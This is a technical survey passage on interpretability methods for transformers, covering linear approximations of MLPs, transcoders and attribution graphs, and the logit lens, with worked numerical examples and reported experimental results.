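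Golden linearizes such a neuron by freezing the whole factor $\text{Swish}(u)$ at 1.76, which leaves a linear function of $v$. This attributes all of the output to the components that supplied $v$ and none to a component that only raised $u$, even if the neuron would have been inactive without it. Freezing attention patterns causes a similar problem.

Relevance patching, the method of *RelP* (2025), divides the credit differently. It scores components as attribution patching does, but with a modified gradient. The modifications come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes an output score back through the network using a set rule for each type of layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies relevance patching to gated MLPs with a "half rule", which leaves the output unchanged and halves the gradient through both factors.

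The next table compares the methods on the neuron with $u=2$ and $v=3$. The half-rule column assumes that Swish's own gate is frozen too.

| | True value | Tangent | $\text{Swish}(u)$ frozen | Half rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change when $u$ rises to 2.2 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Change when $v$ rises to 3.3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Change when both rise | 1.25 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
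| Sum of slopes times inputs | 5.28 (the output) | 11.83 | 5.28 | 5.28 |

The tangent best predicts the effect of small changes. But if one component supplied all of $u$ and all of $v$, removing it would lower the output by 5.28. The frozen factor and the half rule both predict this exactly, while the tangent predicts a fall of 11.83. If the component supplied only $u$, the output would still fall by 5.28, but the half rule would predict 2.64 and the frozen factor 0. The best linear map therefore depends on the size of the change and on which of the neuron's inputs it affects.

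### A change that switches a neuron off

For a ReLU, the tangent and frozen-gate approximations agree, but both can still be wrong. Suppose a neuron's input is 1, the sum of 3 from one earlier component and −2 from everything else. The neuron is active, so its slope is 1, and both approximations predict that removing the component changes the output by −3. The input actually falls to −2 and the output falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1.

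The opposite error occurs when the neuron starts inactive. At an input of −2 its slope is 0, so both methods predict that adding 3 will have no effect, but the output rises from 0 to 1.

A linear approximation of a ReLU neuron is exact as long as the neuron's input stays on the same side of zero. For example, if the input falls from 5 to 2, the approximation correctly predicts that the output falls by 3. Treating a neuron as linear is therefore safe if its input stays well above or well below zero under every intervention being considered. It is risky if the input is close to zero or is a small difference between large contributions. One can find these neurons by comparing each neuron's input with the contributions that make it up.

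### A whole model as one linear map

Golden's detached Jacobian freezes the gates, normalization scales and attention patterns. Its relative error in reproducing the model's output is about $10^{-3}$ at 16-bit precision and about $10^{-6}$ at 32-bit precision. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a retitled version of Golden's paper, reports an error of less than $10^{-13}$ at double precision. The error comes from rounding, since an approximation error would not shrink at higher precision.

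The match is exact because each frozen operation returns the same number as the original operation at that input. A successful reconstruction confirms that the code froze the right factors. It is weak evidence about how the model works, though, because many other matrices reproduce the same output. For one input vector $x$ and one output vector $y$, the matrix

$$\frac{y\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

turns $x$ into $y$ for any network whatsoever. The gated neuron above has a similar freedom. Freezing $v$ and Swish's gate, and leaving $u$ variable, also gives 5.28, but credits the output to entirely different components.

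Golden also finds that the matrices have only a few large singular values, so they strongly amplify a few directions and nearly delete the rest, and concludes that the models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. However, the rank depends on which matrix is chosen, and $yx^\top/\|x\|^2$, which also maps $x$ to $y$, has rank one for every network. The directions are better evidence, because for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of them correspond in the later layers to related words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden", which we would not expect from an arbitrary matrix.

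The matrices hold only at their own input. Golden considers this limitation less important for language models, because their inputs come from a finite list of token embeddings. That is reasonable for dividing up the output of an existing prompt, but circuit analysis also involves ablations and patches, which can put the residual stream in states that no prompt produces.

A pilot steering experiment did apply the matrices to an input other than the one they were computed for. Golden computed the matrices for a phrase such as "The Golden Gate" up to an intermediate layer, applied them to the embeddings of a different prompt, blended the result with that prompt's own activation, and ran the remaining layers normally. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge, and Llama 3.1 8B invented a hiking trail called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon.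 Golden shows one prompt for each of three models. The matrices evidently carry the concept over to another prompt, but the experiment doesn't compare a predicted change with a measured one.

### Fitting one line for every input

For a fixed linear map, one can look for the slope and constant that minimize the average squared error over many inputs. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, showed that this doesn't require running the model on any data if one assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance. Their formulas imply that each neuron's best slope is

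$$s_n=\mathbb E\left[\phi'(z_n)\right]$$

This is the average of the tangent slopes, so the best fixed map is the MLP's average Jacobian. (The Jacobian lens, covered in a later section, averages in the same way over all the remaining layers.)

For ReLU, the average slope is the share of inputs on which the neuron is active. The table compares three neurons whose inputs all have a standard deviation of 1 but different averages. The last two columns show how much of the variance in each neuron's output the best linear and quadratic fits explain.

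| Average input | Neuron active on | Fitted slope | Line explains | Quadratic explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% of inputs | 0.84 | 94% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% of inputs | 0.50 | 73% | 97% |
| −2 | 2.3% of inputs | 0.023 | 9% | 35% |

The line fits a neuron well if it is nearly always active and poorly if it is rarely active. When the third neuron is active, its true slope is 1, which is 44 times the fitted slope. A neuron that responds to something specific, such as the name of one city, is inactive on most text, so it is closer to the third row. A fixed linear map may therefore reproduce most of the layer's average output and still give a poor approximation of the neurons that a circuit analysis is about.

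Belrose and Rigg tested their approximations on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to recognize MNIST handwritten digits. By the end of training, a quadratic function explained over 95% of the variance in the network's output. The share of variance that the linear approximation left unexplained rose sharply from somewhere between training steps 500 and 1,000 until about step 4,000, while the quadratic's hardly changed. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network first learns roughly linear features and then quadratic ones.

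They also tested the linear fit with an intervention. The fitted matrix has ten main directions in the 784-dimensional space of images. Removing the strongest four from every image pushed the original network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to guessing, although a person could still read the digits. So the original network relies on these directions, even though a linear function doesn't fully describe it.

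A quadratic approximation is harder to use in a transformer than a linear one. A residual stream with 768 dimensions has 295,296 products of two entries, and each product needs a coefficient for each of the 768 output dimensions. That makes about 227 million numbers per layer, while the MLP itself has 4.7 million weights. Belrose and Rigg consider second order the highest that is feasible. Unlike a linear map, a quadratic map cannot be multiplied into the neighbouring weight matrices unless the model was designed around such functions, as models with bilinear MLPs are. Belrose and Rigg also acknowledge that their formulas may be unsuitable for some uses because the residual stream need not be Gaussian.

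### Replacing one MLP in GPT-2 and Pythia

Fitting a linear map to recorded transformer activations avoids the Gaussian assumption. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) recorded the inputs and outputs of each MLP on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted a linear map plus a constant, and ran the model with that map in place of the MLP. The table shows the increase in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) when the MLP in a single layer is replaced. It covers only five or six layers of each of the three smaller Pythia models, and it omits the first layer of GPT-2 Medium, which Balogh calls catastrophic to replace.

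| Model | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

In the larger models, replacing a middle-layer MLP with a linear map hurts performance only slightly, and the replacements that hurt more tend to be near the beginning or the end. Weight-based analysis doesn't need to linearize the worst case, Pythia-2.8B's first MLP. This MLP runs in parallel with the first attention layer, and Pythia adds no position vectors to the residual stream, so its input is just the token's embedding. Its output is a fixed vector for each token, so one can compute these vectors once and add them to the embedding matrix without any error.

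A small rise in perplexity when a linear map replaces an MLP doesn't necessarily mean that the MLP is close to linear. If deleting a layer's MLP raised perplexity by 2%, a linear map that raised it by 1.9% would have recovered almost none of the MLP's contribution. Balogh makes the related point that a layer as a whole can be nearly linear even if its MLP is very nonlinear, when the MLP adds little compared with what is already in the stream. The table compares each linear replacement only with the intact model. To know how much of an MLP's contribution the linear map recovers, one would also need to measure the model's performance with that MLP replaced by its average output.

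The average also hides large differences between tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear map raises the loss by 0.003 on the median token, but by at least 0.45 on the worst 5%. Balogh looked for a simple rule to predict which tokens need the nonlinear MLP. Token identity was a poor predictor. Of 221 tokens that needed the nonlinear MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles, 149 occurred often enough in another set to check, and only 47 of those still needed it. A small classifier that takes the MLP's input did only slightly better than chance on individual tokens. It was still useful for saving computation, because the choice between the linear map and the MLP makes little difference on most tokens, but a researcher can't use it to determine whether the linear map holds on a particular prompt.

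Linearizing several MLP layers together can raise perplexity much more than their individual effects would suggest. In GPT-2 Medium, linearizing any one of layers 4 to 15 raised perplexity by at most 2.5%, which would compound to at most about 35% over the twelve layers. Linearizing all twelve at once raised it by 246%, and 300 steps of fine-tuning reduced this increase to 72%.

With more fine-tuning, a version of GPT-2 Medium with four linear MLPs beat the original model by 10.2%. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear MLPs in these layers were harmful, but the control doesn't support this. The control model, which kept all its MLPs and received ordinary fine-tuning, improved by 14.8%, while the linear version improved by 13.5% after further training. Only a version with a learned mixture of the linear map and the original MLP beat the control, improving by 17.3%. The fine-tuned models also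 did worse than the original on fiction, and the linear version was 39% worse. These results show that four middle layers need almost none of their MLPs' nonlinearity once the rest of the model has adapted. As with the removal of LayerNorm, this is a finding about the retrained model.

### The linear share of a whole layer

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, fitted a linear map to a whole layer, attention and MLP together, and reports that it accounts for about three quarters of what the layer adds to the residual stream. Oskin trained the model for this work, with the architecture of GPT-2 small but no biases. For each layer, the map $A$ takes the stream that enters the layer at one position and predicts the stream that leaves it. The predicted update is the difference between the two, $\hat\Delta=xA-x$, and Oskin compared it with the true update $\Delta$ at positions that were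 not used for the fit:

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_p\left\langle\Delta_p,\;\hat\Delta_p/\|\hat\Delta_p\|\right\rangle^2}{\sum_p\|\Delta_p\|^2}}$$

The numerator measures how much of each true update lies along the predicted direction. The median of $s$ across layers is 74%, and 79% in a variant of the model with sigmoid neurons.

The map misses more than a quarter of the update. Because of the square root, 74% is a share of length. The share of squared length, which is what "variance explained" usually refers to, is about 55%. The missed part is perpendicular to the predicted direction, so its length is $\sqrt{1-0.55}$, or about 67%, of the update's length. If the prediction were equally good at every position, the predicted and true updates would be 42 degrees apart. The formula also ignores whether the map predicts the right length, so the error of the map's actual output is at least 67% of the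 update's length.

Most of the linear part is a rotation of the residual stream. Limiting $A$ to rotations, which preserve lengths and angles, still gives a share of 63%. Oskin interprets the fixed map as the architecture's overhead, which moves information between layers and keeps the stream organized whatever the model is about to predict. The first layer reshapes the stream the most, and there the full map explains 35 percentage points more than a rotation does, compared with 11 in the later layers.

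The figure reflects attention as well as MLPs, because the update includes what the attention heads add. The map's only input is the vector at the current position, so information that attention brings from other positions goes into the remainder unless it can be predicted from the current vector.

Oskin tested the map by replacing one layer's output with the map's output at the position being predicted. Among predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, the top token stayed the same in a median of 92%. Less certain predictions would presumably change more easily.

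A harder test replaces every layer's output at that position with the output of the linear maps. The maps alone produced the right token on about a quarter of predictions. For the others, Oskin searched for a small set of components, single neurons or single channels of an attention head, whose actual outputs would restore the token when added back. The median set had 18 of the model's 46,080 components. When Oskin set everything else to zero instead of using the maps, the same search found a median of 16. On these predictions, the linear maps did not reduce the number of components needed to produce the token, although they account for about half the squared length of what each layer writes.

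## Do transcoders give fixed connections between MLP layers?

A linear approximation of an MLP either has to be recomputed for every input or fits rarely active neurons badly. A transcoder avoids both problems by staying nonlinear. It is a wider MLP that researchers train to imitate the original, with units that are easier to interpret.

### From neurons to transcoder features

The virtual weights between the neurons of two MLP layers are fixed numbers, but one neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so a large weight between two neurons is hard to interpret. The features of a sparse autoencoder are easier to interpret, but each usually combines many neurons. A connection from a feature before an MLP to a feature after it therefore passes through the activation functions of all those neurons. For example, if the earlier feature raises the inputs of two ReLU neurons and the later feature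 adds up their outputs, the connection has strength 2 when both neurons are active, 1 when one is, and 0 when neither is.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of the limits of patching on a single prompt. Patching may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether the Polish feature could be active on another prompt without activating the later one.

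Their transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{enc}x+b_{enc}),\qquad \text{TC}(x)=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$$

with far more features than the residual stream has dimensions. Training minimizes

$$\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term rewards matching the MLP's output. The second, the sum of the activations, pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{enc}$), which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{dec}$), which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. The contribution of feature $i$ to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same position, is

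$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the prompt}}\;\underbrace{(\text{dec}_i\cdot\text{enc}_j)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

The nonlinearity is now inside the two features, and the path between them is linear. If the decoder vector is (1, 0, 1) and the encoder vector is (2, −1, 1), their dot product is 3, so an activation of 0.5 contributes 1.5 and an activation of 4 contributes 12. If feature $j$ has a bias of −5 and nothing else contributes, only the activation of 4 activates it.

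As with the virtual weights between neurons, the LayerNorm scale divides every contribution, and the attention weight also multiplies any contribution that passes through an attention head.

The fixed part is useful on its own because multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix gives the direct effect of every vocabulary token on that feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to Polish and similar surnames.

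Dunefsky and colleagues tested how useful such information is by guessing what randomly chosen features respond to. They made each guess from the weights and the activations on numbered prompts, without seeing the text. For one feature in the ninth layer, the connections led back to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, and the examples that activate it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Because knowing which first-layer features are active almost reveals the words, they also ran stricter versions without that information.

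On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat sparse autoencoders in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. In Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 random autoencoder features. Using a transcoder instead of an autoencoder therefore loses little, but a transcoder still differs from the MLP. In GPT-2 small, they studied how the model completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, and replaced the MLP that matters most for this task with a transcoder. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching this took many more neurons. Even the whole transcoder didn't recover all of the performance. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, because that feature raised all the years equally.

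### Cross-layer transcoders

With a separate transcoder for each layer, a chain of connections can become long just because many layers amplify information already in the residual stream, and each one needs its own feature to do so. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

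Their cross-layer transcoder merges such chains. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and turns the rest into zero. $\hat y^\ell$ is the estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$, and a feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. The virtual weight from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ adds up the decoder vectors for the layers between them:

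$$V_{st}=\Big(\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\Big)\cdot W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Merging can also hide part of the mechanism. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders contain Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version lacks this reinforcement, so if the model itself works this way, the shorter explanation gets the mechanism wrong.

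Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the small model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

Replacing all the MLPs at once changes the model's predictions considerably, even though the error is only 11.5%. When the largest transcoder replaced every MLP of the small model, the top token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens.

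### The attribution graph of one prompt

Since the replacement alone is too inaccurate to explain a particular prediction, Ameisen and colleagues correct it for one prompt at a time. They call the result a local replacement model and derive the attribution graph from it in four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and put the transcoder's features in place of every MLP.
2. At each layer and position, add the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate as a constant vector, the error term.
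3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales at the values they took in the original run.
4. For each active feature and each likely output token, run one backward pass that treats every nonlinear component as constant. This gives the strength of all the connections into that feature or token.

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the output logits. The edge from a source feature $s$ at position $c_s$ to a target feature $t$ at position $c_t$ is

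$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^\top J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\,W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the Jacobian between the two points of the residual stream, with MLP outputs, attention patterns and scales held constant. The Jacobian sums over all routes through attention heads and residual connections. Without the heads and the scales, $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the identity and the edge becomes $a_sV_{st}$, so the fixed connection is the part of the edge that stays at one position.

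The incoming edges add up to the input of the target feature before its activation function. Mazur and colleagues, who build the same kind of graph for an image generator, state that this sum is exact apart from a constant when the set of active features is held fixed, because the local replacement model is then an affine function.

The local replacement model also reproduces the original output exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make up for whatever even an untrained transcoder missed. A better test is how much of the graph runs through features instead of error terms. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. In one example graph, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders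 that had the same total number of features. A more lenient score, which gives partial credit when some of a node's inputs come from features, was 0.80 and 0.78, respectively.

Error terms have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

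A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. The small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the pruned graph for this prompt has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns, which the method freezes.

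### Global weights and interference

An attribution graph applies to one prompt, whereas global weights are meant to describe the connections between features in all contexts. The virtual weight $V_{st}$ is the simplest global weight because it depends only on the trained transcoder.

Many of the largest virtual weights don't affect the model's behaviour. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular, and nearly every pair gets some weight. A large positive weight has no effect if the source and target are never active together, either because the source is inactive or because the rest of the input keeps the target below its threshold. Turner, Wu and Batson found the same effect between tokens in a one-layer model, in the virtual weight from "IN" to "utions".

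For every connection of 1,000 features in the small model, Ameisen and colleagues checked on about 150 million tokens whether the two connected features were ever active together. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together. They caution that a larger sample might contain tokens where they are. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games.

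To remove interference, they multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of the activations. The result, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_ja_i]}{\mathbb E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

for a source $i$ and a target $j$. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by how active the target is there. The product is thus an average edge strength over many prompts, for the part of the edge that involves no attention heads. The weighting by $a_j$ reduces the influence of tokens on which the target is only slightly active, where features are often hard to interpret.

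The table shows what this does to four invented sources of one target.

| Source | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| R | 0.05 | 40 | 2 |
| S | −5 | 0 | 0 |

P is pure interference, and TWERA removes it. R's weight is ten times smaller than Q's, but the two tie because R is very active. S inhibits the target so strongly that the target is never active when S is. TWERA therefore gives the pair zero, as it does for P. Ameisen and colleagues report that, in practice, many extremely small virtual weights have large TWERA values and the measure handles inhibition badly.

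TWERA depends on the dataset as well as the weights. If Q were active on only a quarter of the target's tokens in another dataset, its TWERA would fall from 2 to 0.5 and R could become the main input, without any change in the model or the transcoder. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object to TWERA for this reason in *Circuit Insights*. TWERA values often differ a lot from the raw weights, which makes the results sensitive to dataset choice.

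Their own method, WeightLens, uses no dataset. It treats a connection between two features as meaningful only if its weight is more than three standard deviations from the average. The earlier feature's tokens become candidates for what activates the later one, and running the model on those tokens shows which ones do. For features that respond to particular words in any context, the resulting descriptions match or beat those of existing methods.

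The method depends heavily on the final run, because size alone doesn't separate real connections from interference. Many of the unused weights that Ameisen and colleagues found are probably far above such a threshold. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also acknowledge that strong connections don't always hold across contexts, and they still use activations on a dataset for features that depend on context.

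Raw virtual weights are easier to use when the question is narrower. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them, which left 2,931 in the small model. Most of the connections among these features made sense. For example, features for sums such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 connect to features that promote answers ending in 5. The prompts determine which features to look at but don't change the weights between them. The result applies only to addition, whereas weight-based analysis aims for a description that holds in every context.

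### How well the graphs predict the effect of a change

Interventions confirm some parts of a graph almost automatically. If researchers change a source feature in the original model and keep the attention patterns frozen, the direct effect on the target's input is close to the product of the decoder and encoder vectors, because the residual stream is a sum. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether changing a feature that excites a second feature, which excites a third, also changes the third and the output as predicted.

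They ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence computed from the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which features matter most for a given feature. The comparison ranked absolute values, so it doesn't test whether the graph gets the direction or size of the effects right.

In a second experiment, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original small model, then compared the resulting changes to the whole state at each later layer. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the true change. Over later layers, the direction gradually became less accurate, while the size could become extremely inaccurate. Larger transcoders did worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect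 that the frozen normalization scales are responsible, since the original model rescales a changed stream and the local replacement model doesn't. Separate transcoders for each layer gave similar results for direction, and their size error was smaller after one layer but then grew slightly faster.

These figures come from runs in which both models used the frozen attention patterns. In an ordinary run of the real model, a change can also redirect attention, so the predictions are probably worse. The method was accurate for only a few layers, so it is more reliable for the last steps before an output than for long chains that start at the prompt.

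Most interventions in the case studies are coarser. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a group of similar features together and chose the layer range where the effect was largest. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their usual activation to get a clear effect. In the "DAG" example, flipping the sign of the feature for saying a word with "A" as its second letter hardly changed the output, but setting the feature to −5 times its value did change it.

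The results often fit the graph anyway. When Haiku computes 36 + 59 and the researchers suppress the features for a number ending in 6, it answers 98 instead of 95. The tens digit is still correct, and the last digit is the one 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gives 91, while the same logic, using 6 + 6, would give 92.

### Open models

Most of these numbers come from Anthropic's own models, which outsiders can't examine. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that builds attribution graphs for popular open-weights models. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the library computes the direct effect of every active feature, error term and input token on every other feature and output logit, and can set features to chosen values. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published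 joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

Hanna and Ameisen used this library on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and one of their experiments shows that direct connections may explain little of a feature's effect. On prompts where a model wrongly avoided "an" before a word like "accountant", they multiplied the features for the planned word by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply, whereas boosting random features did not help. When they repeated the intervention with all other features frozen, leaving only direct effects, it hurt about as often as it helped. The planning features must therefore work largely through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". Multiplying the planning features' decoder vectors by the unembedding would have missed most of their role.

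Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained a transcoder for each MLP of Gemma-3-4B, which takes images as well as text. When the model was shown a picture of Mars, suppressing the Mars features and activating Earth features from another graph changed the output to Earth. But they ran all their interventions on the model with the transcoders in place, so the experiments confirm the graph for that replacement model and not for the original Gemma. They judged the results by inspection, without a quantitative evaluation. They also found that many nearly identical visual features were active together, and suggest cross-layer transcoders as a possible remedy.

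In image generators, the connections vary even within the replacement. Mazur and colleagues had to give their transcoders for FLUX.1 the current generation step as an extra input. Without it, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The transcoders use the step to rescale the activations that enter the encoder. FLUX.1 also multiplies each MLP's output by a gate that depends on the step and on a summary of the prompt, so the effective product of decoder and encoder vectors changes with both.

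The graphs were still useful for choosing interventions. Mazur and colleagues tried to stop the model from giving an object its typical colour, and raters judged the images without knowing which ones came from an intervention. Changing features picked from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of features picked because they were active together with the target. This is some evidence that the graph's connections contain more information than co-activation statistics.

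Training a transcoder can take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours to train on one H100, a high-end GPU, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version takes about 3,800 hours. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, add that the trained substitute may differ from the model it is supposed to explain. They instead approximate an existing weight matrix by a product of two sparse matrices, $W\approx AB$. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few.

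Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 small and in Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their factors preserved the model's loss as well as transcoders did, with less than 1% of the data. At equal accuracy, the factors typically needed fewer connections than transcoders to account for a task. When the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small together, the errors accumulated, so they had to fine-tune the factors.

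Yan and colleagues' method takes less compute, but it solves a different problem. It factorizes the linear parts of the model and keeps the activation functions, so the strength of a route through an MLP still depends on which of the original neurons are active.

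## What do the logit lens and the tuned lens assume about the remaining layers?

Transcoders and sparse factors describe a model one layer at a time, while a lens replaces all the layers after a chosen point with one linear or affine map. The lens then applies the model's own output step to the result, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Lenses differ mainly in how researchers choose the map.

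### The logit lens

The simplest choice is to leave the stream as it is. This is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in the post *interpreting GPT* (2020). The method normalizes a stream from the middle of the network and multiplies it by the unembedding, as GPT-2 does with the final stream:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream that enters layer $\ell$ at one position, and LN is the model's final LayerNorm. (The original plots left out LayerNorm's learned rescaling and constant, which later work includes.) In the model itself, each remaining layer $k$ adds an update $F_k(h_k)$, which covers its attention and its MLP. With layers numbered from 0 to $L-1$, the true logits are

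$$W_U\,\text{LN}\Big(h_\ell+\sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1}F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as this formula with the whole sum set to zero, which treats every later layer as the identity. This drops the information that later attention heads bring from other positions, the output of later MLPs, and any constant that the later layers add on every input. Only the direct path to the output remains, so the readout is the sum of the direct logit attributions of all earlier components, apart from the LayerNorm scale, which comes from the intermediate stream.

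Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions and the model has no LayerNorm. The first entry is the logit of "Rome" and the second is that of "Paris". If the stream is (2, 1, 4) at some middle layer, the logit lens gives "Rome" 2 and "Paris" 1. A later MLP then adds the third entry to the second, so the final stream is (2, 5, 4) and the model answers "Paris". The evidence for "Paris" was already in the third entry at the middle layer, but the unembedding doesn't use that entry.

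The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. A network could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate the stream at every layer, which would make the readouts nonsense. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why training doesn't produce such a network. Each layer adds to its input, so keeping the same coordinates is easy. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. Belrose and colleagues later replaced each of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers with the identity, one at a time. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely changed the loss. But the logit lens removes all the remaining layers together, which is a much stronger assumption than removing one.

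### A readout by layer

nostalgebraist applied the lens to the 48-layer version of GPT-2 as it read the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an earlier layer gives "oreceptor", and the readout later settles on "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens first gives "million" and ends on a comma, although the abstract continues with "billion". The typical sequence is nonsense in some of the first layers, then words of the right type, then better guesses, and the candidates usually narrow down a lot by the middle of the network.

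In one of the post's examples, a text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the lens's readout only in the very last layers. To copy the word, the model must have kept some representation of it in a form that doesn't look like a prediction. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method shows only some of the information in the activations.

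### Where the identity fails

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, both from 2022, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next word. nostalgebraist had already tried keeping the model's last layer and skipping only the layers before it, but this helped only partly on GPT-Neo.

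The readouts can also be biased towards certain tokens. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's token probabilities over a large amount of text, did the same for the model's final output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives the tokens the model favours about a sixteenth of the probability that the final output gives them, on a geometric average. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. A change in the readout from one layer to the next may therefore come from a shift in this bias and have little to do with the text.

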